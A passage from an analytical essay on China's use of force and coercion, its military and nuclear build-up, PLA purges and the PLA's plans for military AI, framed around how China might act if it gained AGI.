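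The count leaves out the Korean War and the 1979 invasion of Vietnam because China wasn't fighting for territory in either. Including them would make the decline in China's use of force look steeper. Adding later events would make it look less steep, since China took control of Scarborough Shoal from the Philippines in 2012 and fought India in 2020.

Fravel explains the pattern by China's bargaining power in each dispute, meaning how much of the disputed land it holds and how well its armed forces can reach the rest. China has tended to use force when a rival was improving its position, particularly if China held little of the land. For example, in July 1954 Mao told the Politburo, the party's top leadership group, that China had to find a way to prevent a defence treaty between the United States and Taiwan. China began shelling a Taiwanese-held island in September, but the United States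 and Taiwan signed the treaty in December anyway. China never used force against neighbours it could have beaten easily, such as Burma and Kazakhstan.

Fravel's explanation fits the commitment problem. It suggests that China would be less dangerous if it were pulling ahead than if American AI made Taiwan much harder to take.

However, in most of these cases China was too weak to take what it wanted. It shelled Taiwanese-held islands just off its coast to show resolve because it could not invade Taiwan itself. A China confident of winning might not wait for its position to worsen. Fravel's forecast is also a reason for caution, because in 2008 he judged that agreements had "effectively neutralized" the disputes with India and over the Spratlys, but both became much more tense as China grew stronger.

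Fravel's *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* found that China became readier to compromise because of trouble at home, including the revolt in Tibet, the Tiananmen protests and separatist violence in Xinjiang. According to Taffer's *No longer the status quo?*, more than half of the 17 settlements date from 1991 or later. The easier disputes are now settled, so concessions will probably be rarer.

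### China's advance in the South China Sea

Most of what China has done in the South China Sea falls short of force, so a count of battles misses it. Chubb, in *Measuring state behavior in maritime and territorial disputes*, built a dataset to fill this gap. It covers "assertiveness", which Chubb defines as statements and actions that strengthen a state's position in a dispute, and divides it into four types:

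- declarative: laws, diplomatic notes and other statements of a claim
- demonstrative: patrols, surveys, construction and other acts of administration that do not directly confront anyone
- coercive: threats or punishment, such as sanctions, warning shots or blocking a rival's ships
- use of force: military attack or the seizure of a disputed place

Chubb compared China's behavior in the South China Sea year by year from 1970 to 2015 and found 132 changes in which China acted in a new way, more often, or over a wider area than the year before. Foreign journalists paid little attention to the sea before the 1990s, so news reports alone would have exaggerated the rise. Chubb therefore also used internal Chinese chronologies and the yearbooks of Chinese maritime agencies.

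China strengthened its position in some way in all but four of those 46 years, and the last exception was 1990. It made about 1.8 new moves a year in ordinary periods, but averaged between 3.0 and 5.1 a year in four surges that began in 1973, 1987, 1992 and 2007. The first three surges lasted two or three years, while the fourth was still under way in 2015. China took 19 new or stronger coercive actions from 2007 to 2015, compared with 13 in the previous 37 years.

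The first three surges were partly opportunistic. In 1974, for example, China seized the western Paracels from South Vietnam when the South Vietnamese government was close to collapse and its protector, the United States, wanted better relations with Beijing. In 1992 the Soviet Union had just dissolved, and American forces were withdrawing from much of East Asia.

The change in 2007 is harder to explain by opportunity, because it came before the global financial crisis weakened the United States and five years before Xi took power. Chubb traces it to October 2000, when the government allocated 1.6 billion yuan for 13 large patrol ships. The first ship arrived in late 2004, and regular patrols of the South China Sea started in early 2007. In 2012 two patrol ships were close enough to stop the Philippine navy from arresting Chinese fishermen at Scarborough Shoal, which led to China's takeover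 of the shoal.

Greater capability thus led to more coercion, but only after about seven years. China's restraint in the first years after it developed AGI might therefore be weak evidence of what it would do once it had turned the technology into ships and trained crews. Chubb also sees little reason to think another leader would have been much less assertive than Xi, so a change of leader might make less difference than people hope.

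China wanted to control these waters long before it had the ships to patrol them. After taking the western Paracels in 1974, it quickly started surveying the seas to the south, collecting data on everything from fish to magnetic fields. The United Nations had opened negotiations on a new law of the sea in 1973, and Chubb argues that these talks made Beijing interested in controlling the sea around the islands as well as the islands themselves. China's aims therefore grew while it was still poor, and wealth later gave it the means to pursue them.

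The dataset is good evidence that China became more coercive, but only a rough measure of how much, because a total count gives a new regulation the same weight as the seizure of a reef. The dataset also can't show whether China would have stopped at its old claims if it had been strong enough to take everything it wanted.

### When China chooses coercion

In a study of China's choice of methods, the political scientist Ketian Zhang (2019) listed occasions between 1990 and 2015 when another country took or built on a reef in the South China Sea, or looked for oil in disputed waters, and recorded whether China responded with coercion. Even in its most coercive years, China used coercion less than 40% as often as such occasions arose.

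Zhang argues that Beijing weighs the benefit of looking resolute against the economic cost of coercion and the risk of a backlash. Coercion can lose China markets or supplies that it needs, and it can push the target to turn to the United States for protection. In Zhang's account, Beijing coerces when looking resolute is important and the economic cost is low, and it avoids military means when the risk of a backlash is high.

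| Period | Need to look resolute | Economic cost | Risk of a backlash | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | High | Low | Low | Coerced rivals, sometimes with its navy |
| 2000–06 | Low | High | Not decisive | Did not use coercion |
| 2007–15 | High | Low | High | Used sanctions, diplomatic pressure and civilian ships |

Using military force in the South China Sea carried little risk for China in the 1990s, according to Zhang (2023), in *Coercion in the South China Sea*, because American forces had left their base at Subic Bay in the Philippines and Washington was focused on Europe. By 2012 Chinese officials were more worried about the United States, and a former Chinese naval officer told Zhang that the American navy might intervene if China used military means. Economic pressure on the Philippines looked much safer, because China accounted for about 30% of Philippine trade,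 while the Philippines accounted for less than 1% of China's. China restricted imports of Philippine bananas.

Zhang concludes that greater power did not make China more likely to use military force, since it used military coercion when it was weaker. But China did not become less coercive overall. Zhang counts ten cases under Hu Jintao, all from 2007 onwards, and six in Xi's first three years, or about two a year in both periods. The count covers only China's responses to other countries' actions, so it leaves out the seven artificial islands that China built in the Spratlys from 2013, probably its largest gain in the area. Chinese officials also had an incentive to tell an interviewer that they were reacting to provocations.

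If Zhang is right, AGI could weaken both restraints on China. Economic growth might make China less dependent on any one neighbour's market, and better weapons might make it less afraid of American intervention. China could then become more willing to use its navy against the Philippines.

### The Philippines since 2016

In July 2016 an international tribunal ruled that China's claim to rights across most of the South China Sea had no legal basis. China rejected the ruling, but for several months it let Philippine boats fish at Scarborough Shoal and avoided new confrontations over oil. But by mid-2017 China was reportedly pressing Vietnam to stop drilling off the Vietnamese coast, according to Chubb's *Dynamics of Assertiveness in the South China Sea*. Chubb's preliminary count for the following years is five to seven new moves a year, two or three of them coercive, close to the rate before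 the ruling.

The artificial islands made this pressure easier to sustain by giving Chinese trawlers a nearby place to shelter and resupply. Hundreds of these trawlers, many from a militia that works with the armed forces, have at times gathered around reefs that the Philippines claims. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, the navy usually waits behind the coast guard and militia as an implicit threat, while the ships in front stop short of lethal force.

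China's pressure at sea has sometimes come close to lethal force. In June 2024 Chinese coast guards with knives and axes boarded Philippine navy boats that were taking supplies to Second Thomas Shoal, where a few Filipino marines live on a grounded warship. One Filipino sailor lost a thumb. The next month the two governments agreed on a temporary arrangement for supplies, and later deliveries went much more smoothly. But in August 2025 a Chinese destroyer crashed into a Chinese coast guard ship while both were chasing a Philippine vessel near Scarborough Shoal, and in September China declared a nature reserve there.

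China is more willing to risk a deadly accident than it was in the early 2000s, but it has avoided firing on Philippine ships, although it could easily sink them. The most likely reason is that the United States has a defence treaty with the Philippines and has said the treaty covers attacks on Philippine public vessels in the South China Sea. This restraint is therefore weak evidence about how China would behave if it no longer feared American forces.

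### Air and naval pressure on Taiwan

China's military activity around Taiwan has grown faster. Taiwan's defence ministry counted about 380 Chinese military flights into its air defence identification zone in 2020, about 1,700 in 2022, more than 3,000 in 2024 and roughly 3,700 in 2025. The zone, where Taiwan asks foreign aircraft to identify themselves, extends well beyond the island's airspace. Together, the flights tire Taiwan's pilots and could make preparations for an attack harder to notice.

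China has also held a series of large exercises, most of them shortly after political events that it disliked:

- August 2022: missile launches and drills around the island after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei
- April 2023: Joint Sword, after Taiwan's president met Pelosi's successor in California
- May 2024: Joint Sword-2024A, three days after the inauguration of President Lai Ching-te, whom Beijing calls a separatist
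- October 2024: Joint Sword-2024B, after Lai's National Day speech
- April 2025: Strait Thunder-2025A, after Lai called China a "foreign hostile force"
- December 2025: Justice Mission-2025, less than two weeks after the United States announced arms sales to Taiwan worth about $11 billion, which Scobell and He describe as its largest package ever

The timing fits Fravel's view that Beijing acts when it thinks its position is weakening. But an exercise takes weeks or months to plan, so Chinese commanders probably planned some of these in advance and waited for an occasion. The flights between exercises are harder to explain as responses to particular events, because they have continued at high levels in quiet months. This suggests that China flies more partly because it has the means to.

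Zhang's definition of military coercion includes exercises meant to intimidate. By that standard, China has returned to military coercion on a far larger scale than in the 1990s, despite a high risk of backlash. This is consistent with Zhang's theory, in which states accept worse consequences over the issues they care about most. China's preference for civilian ships in the South China Sea is therefore a poor guide to how it acts towards Taiwan.

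### Economic pressure, bases and arms sales

China has used trade to punish a growing range of behaviour. It cut salmon imports from Norway after the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize went to a Chinese dissident, and it hurt South Korean retailers and tourism after South Korea accepted an American missile defence system in 2016. In 2020 it restricted imports of Australian wine, barley and coal after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. In November 2025 it halted seafood imports from Japan after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said an attack on Taiwan could lead Japan to use force.

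These measures often fail. Australia did not give in, and China had lifted nearly all of the restrictions by the end of 2024. But the measures show that China is willing to punish other countries for much more than challenges to its territory.

China applied this pressure further from home in a dispute over two ports at the Panama Canal. *The Defensive Aggressor* (Chan 2026) reports that after American pressure led to the removal of a Hong Kong company from the ports, Beijing summoned executives of Maersk and MSC, the shipping firms that temporarily took over. Zenobia Chan, who co-wrote *What Does China Want?*, writes that China sees itself as securing its trade routes, while others see coercion. A country whose trade depends on distant ports will have interests far from home even if it doesn't want to rule anyone.

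China's military presence has spread more slowly than its trade. China opened its base in Djibouti in 2017. In April 2025 it opened a joint support and training centre with Cambodia at the Ream naval base, where Chinese warships had been staying since late 2023. Cambodia denies that Ream is a Chinese base. The US Defense Department has listed more than a dozen other countries where it thinks China has considered military facilities, though China may not be able to get them. The United States, by comparison, has hundreds of military sites abroad.

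China's arms sales also suggest that its reach is limited. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China supplied 5.9% of the world's major arms exports in 2020–24, compared with 43% for the United States. Pakistan bought almost two-thirds of China's exports. These sales help Pakistan against India, a rival of both countries, but give China little of the worldwide influence that the United States gets from arming its allies.

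### Promises kept and broken

In September 2015 Xi stood beside President Obama at the White House and said that China "does not intend to pursue militarization" in the Spratlys. China was then building three runways there long enough for bombers. It has since equipped its artificial islands with radar, anti-ship missiles and hangars for fighter jets. When it deployed the missiles in 2018, it blamed an increase in American naval patrols. Chubb doubts this explanation because the deployment fits a decades-old plan.

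Chinese officials have argued that defensive equipment does not count as militarisation. Xi also stated an intention, which can change, rather than a binding promise. But if his words allowed for missiles and fighter hangars, they gave other countries almost no reassurance. A Chinese promise not to seek military advantage from AI could be equally empty.

Some earlier Chinese statements were false. After the Philippines found Chinese structures on Mischief Reef in 1995, China's embassy in Manila said that low-level officials had acted without the government's knowledge. Chubb cites the recollections of Liu Guojun, the fisheries official who organised the operation. Liu recalled that he received a top-secret order in August 1994 and that two vice-ministers told him "the higher levels" had made the decision.

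China's promise about Hong Kong was far more formal. In a 1984 declaration with Britain, China agreed that the territory would keep its freedoms and a high degree of autonomy for 50 years after the handover in 1997. Beijing imposed a broad national security law there in 2020, and Britain has said since 2021 that China is in breach of the declaration, which China denies. Many people in Taiwan conclude that they couldn't trust a similar offer from Beijing.

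But China has kept other agreements. It has not tried to retake land it gave up in its border settlements, even though it is now far stronger than most of the countries involved. In 2023 China published an official map that put the whole of an island it had agreed to share with Russia inside its own borders, but it did nothing to enforce the claim. In 2002 China and its Southeast Asian neighbours promised not to settle uninhabited reefs, and China has largely kept to the letter of that promise, since it built its artificial islands on reefs it already held.

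China seems most reliable when an agreement is precise, ends a dispute and benefits both sides. It has been less reliable when keeping its word would have meant giving up a valuable advantage over a weaker party. AGI could create many more advantages of that kind, so a general promise of restraint made beforehand would deserve little trust. A precise agreement would deserve more if each country could check the other's compliance.

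### Limited aims or growing ones?

One reading of this record is that China has wanted roughly the same things for decades and now enforces its claims harder. Chan calls China a "defensive aggressor" whose goals are regime stability, prosperity and territorial integrity, and whose tools are becoming more powerful. E-International Relations' *Continuity and Change* points out that many of China's boldest moves in the South China Sea came when it was weak. Power therefore can't be the source of its claims there. The other reading is that China's aims grow with its power, from islands to the seas around them and then to influence over ports in Panama.

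Both readings predict more coercion from a stronger China, so the rise in coercion doesn't show which is right. New territorial claims would be better evidence. China has made very few since it became rich, and none against the many neighbours with which it has settled its borders. In a partial exception, China said in 2020 that an area in eastern Bhutan was in dispute, although the two governments had not discussed it in decades of border talks.

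What China does after it gets what it wants is also evidence about its aims. It settled its land borders with Russia and Central Asia and stopped there, but at sea it took the rest of the Paracels and moved south within months. This may be because a border treaty draws a line that both sides accept, while China's claim to the sea has never had clear limits. If China took Taiwan, a later reduction of its forces along that coast would be strong evidence that its aims are limited, while a new campaign against Japan's nearby islands would be strong evidence that they are not.

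Signs that China wanted more than to defend its claims might appear before a war. Examples would be continued pressure on a rival that had stopped challenging China, or coercion over interests that China had never described as vital. China's trade restrictions already fit this pattern to some extent, but its military pressure has stayed close to old disputes.

The Chinese government has never formally claimed Japan's Ryukyu Islands, which include Okinawa and its large American bases. In 2013, however, People's Daily published an article by two Chinese scholars who argued that the ownership of the islands was unresolved. If China formally claimed them after a leap in AI capability, the theory that it was only enforcing old claims would be very hard to defend.

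## China's military build-up and its limits

Warships and missiles take years to design and build, so a country's purchases are evidence of the wars its leaders expect, even if they reveal little in public. China's purchases are much better suited to a war over Taiwan, with the United States intervening, than to a bid for worldwide supremacy. They are weaker evidence of motive, since a country would buy many of the same weapons whether it was acting out of fear or ambition.

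### What China spends

In March 2026 the Chinese government proposed a defence budget of 1.91 trillion yuan, or about $277 billion. The 7% increase was the smallest since 2021, according to China Daily's *China proposes 7% increase in defense budget for 2026*.

China spends more on its military than its announced budget shows, because the budget omits items such as the paramilitary police and some weapons research. The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), an annual report to the US Congress, estimates that China spent $304–377 billion in 2024, when the announced budget was $231 billion. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026), estimates that China spent $336 billion in 2025 and the United States $954 billion. This comparison probably understates China's strength in Asia, because soldiers and shipyard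 workers cost less in China and the United States spreads its forces around the world.

SIPRI estimates that China spent 1.7% of its GDP on its armed forces in both 2016 and 2025. The United States spent 3.1% in 2025 and Russia 7.5%. Even the Pentagon's highest estimate of Chinese military spending would be only about 2% of China's economy. Those who think China's aims are limited can fairly argue that a government bent on dominance would have spent a growing share of national income on its military, as Germany and Japan did in the 1930s.

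But China's economy grew so fast that the same share bought far more. Its military spending rose by 62% in real terms between 2016 and 2025, while American spending rose by 11%. An ambitious government might also choose to hold the share steady if it believed that the Soviet Union had ruined itself by overspending and that China's position would improve with time. The share measures how much the leaders will give up for military power, which isn't the same as how much power they want.

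AGI would make this distinction more important. If it tripled the size of China's economy, military spending at 1.7% of GDP would come to about $1 trillion a year, more than the United States spent in 2025. Unless its rivals grew too, China could gain military superiority in Asia without Beijing giving the PLA a larger share of GDP.

Defence spending may soon start to rise as a share of GDP. China's growth target for 2026 is 4.5–5%, its lowest in decades (Fatimah, 2026, *China sets lower growth target as domestic consumption lags*). With little inflation, a 7% increase in the defence budget would outpace the economy. Forecasters expect growth to slow to 3–4% by 2030. If the budget were still rising by 7% a year then, the government would have to give up more of its other goals to pay for it, which would be better evidence of military ambition than the increases of the boom years.

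### The goals for 2027, 2035 and 2049

Chinese leaders have set three public deadlines for modernising the PLA. The official wording is vague, and most of the detail is secret.

| Deadline | Official goal | Common interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Speed up the development of mechanised, networked and "intelligentized" forces | Be able to win a war over Taiwan despite American intervention |
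| 2035 | "Basically complete" the modernisation of the armed forces | Use AI and other advanced technology throughout the PLA |
| 2049 | Have "world-class" armed forces | Match or surpass the American military |

"Intelligentized" is the PLA's word for forces in which AI shapes sensing, decisions and weapons.

The party announced the 2027 goal in October 2020. PLA writers connect it to the ability to win a decisive victory, restrain the United States with nuclear and other strategic power, and keep other countries from joining in. The Pentagon infers that the victory would be over Taiwan in a war involving American forces, since that is the hardest war the PLA plans for.

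The Pentagon states without qualification in its report's summary that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. In the detailed chapters, however, it judges that Chinese leaders remain unsure whether the PLA could seize the island while holding off US forces. The summary also highlights the Chinese term "national total war", which a later chapter explains as mobilising the whole country. Although the term sounds like a plan for conquest, that chapter adds that the PLA would probably still keep its political aims limited.

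The PLA's deadline for being able to fight does not mean that China has decided to fight. American intelligence agencies concluded in March 2026 that China does not plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and has no fixed timetable for unification, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026). They also said Chinese officials think an invasion would "carry a high risk of failure". Focus Taiwan's *China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) reported that the agencies think Beijing would prefer not to use force but is keeping the option. Some China experts dispute the judgement about 2027, according to The Washington Times (2026). Even if the agencies are right, a PLA that met its deadline would let Xi act quickly in a crisis, or if AI seemed to have improved the odds of success.

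The 2049 goal is the most relevant to global dominance and the hardest to interpret. Tirk (2026), in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*, takes it to mean the strongest military in the world, able to deploy anywhere. Fravel has argued that "world-class" is a standard for developing the PLA and reveals little about where China would use it. The Pentagon considers it logical that a richer China will build a force with worldwide reach. That may prove correct, but Scobell and He criticise this kind of inference from wealth to ambition.

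These goals, like other official statements, are a poor guide to what China would want if it had AGI, because its leaders had adopted all of the goals by 2020.

### What the forces are suited to

China's missiles are its main means of keeping American forces away from its coast. The DF-17 and DF-21 can hit ships or land targets 1,500–2,000 kilometres away, and the DF-26 can reach 3,000–4,000 kilometres, far enough to hit American bases on Guam. *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (Erickson, 2025) highlights a new disclosure that the DF-27 can also attack ships. Its range is 5,000–8,000 kilometres, enough to reach Hawaii and part of the continental United States. China has more than 500 satellites that can help find targets. Its submarines are mostly diesel-powered and suit nearby waters better than distant oceans.

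None of these weapons can occupy territory. They would help China resist an attack, but they would also shield an invasion of Taiwan from American interference. Tirk reports that China's air force has also more than doubled its number of hardened aircraft shelters. These would protect its aircraft from a surprise attack, but also from retaliation if China started a war.

The forces and training grounds for an invasion of Taiwan have a clearer purpose, because China would need none of them to defend the mainland. The army has six amphibious brigades, four of them in the command opposite the island. Tirk uses satellite images and other evidence to describe training grounds with mock-ups of Taiwan's presidential office, its foreign ministry and one of its air bases. The air force has also turned old fighters into attack drones whose range suits them only to operations over Taiwan.

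The largest gap is in transport. The Pentagon thinks China almost certainly lacks the ships and aircraft for a large-scale landing, and it sees no sign that the navy is greatly expanding its fleet of tank landing ships. Some analysts conclude from this that Beijing isn't serious about invading. Tirk answers that the PLA has increasingly practised with civilian vehicle ferries since 2020 and is buying special barges to bring more troops ashore once it holds a beach. The ferries may not make an invasion feasible, because they would be easy targets and hard to unload without a pier. Still, the PLA's practice with them makes the shortage of landing ships weaker evidence of restraint.

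AGI could help commanders coordinate a landing, which is among the most complicated operations in war, but China would still need ships to carry soldiers across the Taiwan Strait. China builds more commercial ships than any other country and could probably build the ships it lacks faster than most countries could.

A blockade would require far less transport than a landing. China could use ships, aircraft and missiles to cut off Taiwan's imports for weeks or months, and could also strike military bases or government buildings. But Taiwan's government could refuse to surrender. The Pentagon therefore expects a landing to appeal more to Chinese leaders if they lose confidence in their other options.

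China has three aircraft carriers for operations further away and aims to have nine by 2035, according to the Pentagon. The United States has eleven. Nine would be more than China needs to defend its coast, though some could be useful near Taiwan. In October 2024 a Chinese carrier group sailed east of the island during a simulated blockade.

China has done much less to support large forces overseas. It has no developed command structure for them, and new bases would need host governments' consent. In 2024 an exercise in Tanzania gave the PLA what Tirk calls a rare opportunity to send a battalion-size force, usually several hundred soldiers, far from home. By comparison, the United States sent about half a million troops to the Persian Gulf for the 1991 war.

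China is therefore a long way from being able to impose its will by force on countries outside Asia. Its ability to strike distant countries is growing much faster than its ability to invade them. In its annual threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) counts the oceans that separate the United States from other great powers among America's advantages, but warns that China is developing new ways to deliver weapons to American territory.

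### The nuclear expansion

China kept its nuclear arsenal small for more than fifty years after its first test, but it has roughly doubled its warheads since 2019. The American figures below come from annual reports to Congress, and the independent figures come from the Stockholm institute's yearbooks.

| Year | US government estimate | Independent estimate (January) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Low 200s | 320 |
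| 2021 | Over 400 | 350 |
| 2023 | Over 500 | 410 |
| 2024 | Low 600s | 500 |
| 2025 | None published | 600 |

The American estimate for 2020 was well below the independent one, so part of the jump in 2021 may have been a correction of an earlier undercount. The Pentagon thinks production slowed in 2024 but still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Reaching 1,000 would take about 65 new warheads a year, while American estimates suggest China added roughly 100 a year from 2020 to 2024.

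Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, criticises the lack of a figure for 2025 and quotes an American general's remark that China had "outpaced every previous estimate". But China has probably fallen behind schedule on two reactors that would let it make new plutonium for weapons. Even 1,000 warheads would be far fewer than the roughly 3,700 in the United States' stockpile and 4,300 in Russia's.

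In 2021 American researchers studying commercial satellite images found that China was building three fields of missile silos, with about 320 silos in all. The Pentagon thinks China has now put missiles in more than 100 of them. Silos can't move, which makes them vulnerable to a surprise attack, but an enemy that aimed two warheads at each would use about 640, more than a third of the warheads the United States has deployed. The enemy would have to target even the empty silos if it couldn't tell which ones held missiles.

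China is also learning to launch its missiles before an attack can destroy them. Its satellites can reportedly detect an incoming missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. In December 2024 the PLA practised launching several long-range missiles in quick succession. Launching on warning would make retaliation more certain, but it would leave Chinese leaders only minutes to decide whether the warning was real.

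Beijing has never fully explained the expansion. Its officials say China keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level national security requires, and repeat the promise never to use nuclear weapons first. In January 2022 Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, denied that China was dramatically expanding its nuclear capabilities, but said it would continue to modernise them. The silos make that denial hard to believe. The claim about a minimum is harder to disprove, because Beijing has never given a number and could argue that a greater threat requires more warheads.

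**Securing retaliation.** Fravel and two Norwegian colleagues argued in 2023 that China's nuclear build-up was mainly a response to American missile defences, sensors and precise conventional weapons, which might destroy or block a small nuclear force. The silos and early-warning satellites fit this explanation well. If this explanation is right, China would build more missiles if American AI made them easier to find. If China used AI to protect its missiles from attack, it might feel able to stop building more.

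China may be expanding its arsenal to gain leverage, since a larger one might make Washington hesitate to defend Taiwan. The Pentagon thinks Beijing increasingly wants its nuclear forces to limit outside involvement in a conventional war. It also judges that China is probably developing weapons with yields below 10 kilotons, less than the Hiroshima bomb, for limited strikes on military targets. China wouldn't need such weapons to threaten American cities, so they are better evidence for this explanation than the silos are. China may also have noticed that fear of Russian nuclear weapons helped keep NATO troops out of Ukraine, though it was already building the silos before Russia's full-scale invasion.

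**Seeking status.** Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that Chinese leaders see a large nuclear arsenal as a symbol of national strength that would push the United States to accept China's rise. This could explain why Xi ordered an expansion without a detailed strategy for using the weapons. The explanation is hard to test, because almost any new weapon might add to China's prestige. If China is seeking status, it might not be satisfied until it has as many warheads as the United States.

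The evidence seems to best support the view that China wants to secure its ability to retaliate, because most of the visible changes would help its missiles survive an attack or launch before they are hit. Nothing suggests that China could soon disarm the United States, which keeps nuclear-armed submarines at sea. But even an arsenal meant only for retaliation could make China bolder over Taiwan, much as nuclear weapons made Pakistan bolder in Kashmir.

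### Inexperience, corruption and purges

The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so hardly any of its serving soldiers have fought in one. The Pentagon expects it to have trouble coordinating strikes by different services and quickly finding out what its missiles have hit. Exercises can reduce these problems but are a poor substitute for fighting a real enemy.

Corruption makes the PLA's strength hard to judge, probably even for Xi. The Pentagon links corruption to malfunctioning lids on missile silos and possibly to the sinking of a new submarine at its pier. In March 2024 General He Weidong, then a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, complained about low-quality equipment and false reports to the leadership. A year later he disappeared from public view, and the party expelled him in October 2025.

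Xi appointed six officers to the commission in 2022. By January 2026 he had purged five of them: He Weidong, Li Shangfu, Miao Hua, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. Only Zhang Shengmin, the commission's head of discipline, remained. Zhang Youxia and Liu had fought against Vietnam, so the PLA lost two of its few senior commanders with combat experience.

The party's newspapers accused Zhang Youxia and Liu of corruption, undermining the party's control of the PLA and delaying progress towards the 2027 goals. According to Tirk, some outside analysts think Xi saw the generals as obstacles to military readiness, while others think he feared their political influence. If Xi removed them for being too slow, he may be serious about going to war, whereas removing them as rivals would mean he put his own control ahead of readiness. He could have had both motives.

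Tirk expects the purge to weaken strategic leadership and large joint operations but to have little effect on ordinary units. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, similarly found that the crackdown had left gaps in command and hurt short-term readiness, according to The Standard's *China boosts defence spending 7pc in drive to modernise by 2035*. The institute still expected modernisation to continue, and SIPRI saw no new limits on spending in 2025.

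The purges probably make an invasion of Taiwan less likely for the next year or two. They are weak evidence about the 2030s, when new commanders will have had time to settle in and the PLA may be less corrupt. If Xi is cautious partly because he can't trust what his generals tell him, AI that gave him more reliable information about the PLA could make him less cautious, or more so if it showed the PLA was unprepared.

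### Does the PLA exist to fight or to protect the party?

Some analysts doubt that the PLA's main purpose is war. Timothy Heath of RAND argued in 2025 that it remains focused on keeping the Communist Party in power, and that its modern weapons serve largely to make the party look strong and successful. He noted that political education takes up as much as 40% of training time. If he is right, the build-up is poor evidence that China plans to fight, and the PLA may be much weaker than its equipment suggests.

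Tirk replies that most of what the PLA buys, such as anti-ship missiles and military satellites, would be useless for controlling the Chinese public. The People's Armed Police, a separate force of about 500,000, now has the main responsibility for suppressing unrest, and since 2018 it has answered only to the central leadership. The PLA has also reorganised its reserves to provide trained specialists in wartime, which would do little to impress the public.

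Tirk is persuasive about what the equipment is for, but Heath's argument still matters for how well the PLA would use it. Xi has shown that he will remove his most senior commanders even when doing so greatly weakens the PLA's leadership. Officers who have seen this may hide bad news or wait for orders when they need to act quickly. The PLA could therefore fight badly in a war over Taiwan even if it is preparing for one in earnest.

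The dispute also bears on whether AI, by making the party more secure, would reduce its interest in military power. The police already do most of the work of protecting the party from Chinese citizens, so a more secure party would have little reason to cut the PLA. Better surveillance could make much of the PLA unnecessary if that protection were the PLA's main job.

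## What the Chinese military wants from AI

China designed most of its current ships and missiles before anyone knew how capable AI would become. The PLA's plans for AI are newer, so they show more directly how it might use AGI. These plans appear in doctrine, Xi's speeches, the military press and, most usefully, thousands of public notices in which the PLA tells Chinese companies what it wants to buy.

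### Intelligentized warfare

PLA doctrine divides military modernisation into three stages. Mechanisation equips forces with advanced machinery, such as tanks and aircraft. Informatisation connects their sensors, weapons and headquarters through networks. Intelligentisation adds AI to interpret the data from these networks and speed up decisions. The stages overlap, and the PLA is still working on its networks.

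*Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) argues that intelligentized warfare became the PLA's main model of future war in the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a book on doctrine from China's National Defense University.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes two ideas that help explain the PLA's interest in AI. The first is system destruction warfare. PLA planners think an enemy force stops working when its parts can't communicate, so they would strike its sensors, headquarters and networks instead of trying to destroy all of it. In a war over Taiwan, for example, the PLA might try to cut the links between American ships and satellites. The second idea is multi-domain precision warfare, which uses AI to find those weak points and coordinate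 the strikes.

PLA theorists also treat people's beliefs and emotions as a battlefield, which they call the cognitive domain. They hope to weaken an enemy's morale and influence its leaders, ideally without fighting. If AI made this work, China could gain control of Taiwan without the risks of an invasion, and how many landing ships it has would matter much less.

These ideas would suit a weaker force trying to stop a stronger one, but also an attacker trying to win before help arrived. The United States also uses AI in war, including in its 2026 air campaign against Iran. A PLA Daily commentary called that campaign a "turning point" for AI-driven warfare and urged the PLA to adopt AI faster, according to Liu Zhen's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*. So at least some of the PLA's interest in AI is a reaction to what American forces can already do.

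### Instructions from Xi and advice from a general

On 30 July 2026 Xi led a Politburo study session on military modernisation. *Xi Focus* (2026), an English report by the state news agency Xinhua, says he called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and wanted the PLA to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". He also said that fighting ability was the test of modernisation, which suggests he wants AI that works in combat.

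Xi said the purpose was to protect China's "sovereignty, security and development interests". That phrase closely matches Beijing's core interests, so it covers a war over Taiwan but isn't a call for worldwide supremacy. Much of the speech was about keeping the PLA loyal to the party and free of corruption.

The next month, *China Military Science*, a leading defence journal, published two articles on AI and command. InternetUA's *Китайські військові теоретики окреслили роль ШІ у війнах майбутнього* (2026) relayed Bloomberg's report on them. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote that the PLA should collect huge amounts of battlefield data, have algorithms produce the best plans, and use AI to automate decisions in real time. The other article, by scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology, more cautiously proposed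 that people and machines make decisions together, with algorithms helping commanders to plan.

Zhu also thinks China could gain relatively large strategic advantages from fairly small investments and create unique means of deterrence. This sounds like the reasoning of a country that expects to remain behind in some areas and wants to make up for it cheaply. But deterrence could mean discouraging an attack on China or discouraging the United States from defending Taiwan. Zhu runs a university that would benefit if the PLA took this advice, so the article is better evidence of what senior officers are proposing than of what the leadership has decided.

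### Nine thousand requests

Procurement notices are better evidence than speeches, because the PLA has to tell suppliers what it wants. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to select and translate the documents, then read a large subset by hand. They focused on command, intelligence, surveillance, communications, cyber operations and targeting, and left most robots and autonomous vehicles for later studies.

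The PLA's requests were often very specific:

- **Command:** a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles, and software to predict unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data
- **War at sea:** tools to track ships by combining data from many sensors, recognise submarines from sonar, and help torpedoes find their targets
- **Space:** algorithms to work out a satellite's orbit, which way it is facing and what equipment it probably carries
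- **Influence:** a searchable library for making fake video and audio, drawing on material in at least ten languages, and portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet
- **Security:** cameras that recognise people in masks, storage for at least five million faces, and software to check phones for gambling and risky apps

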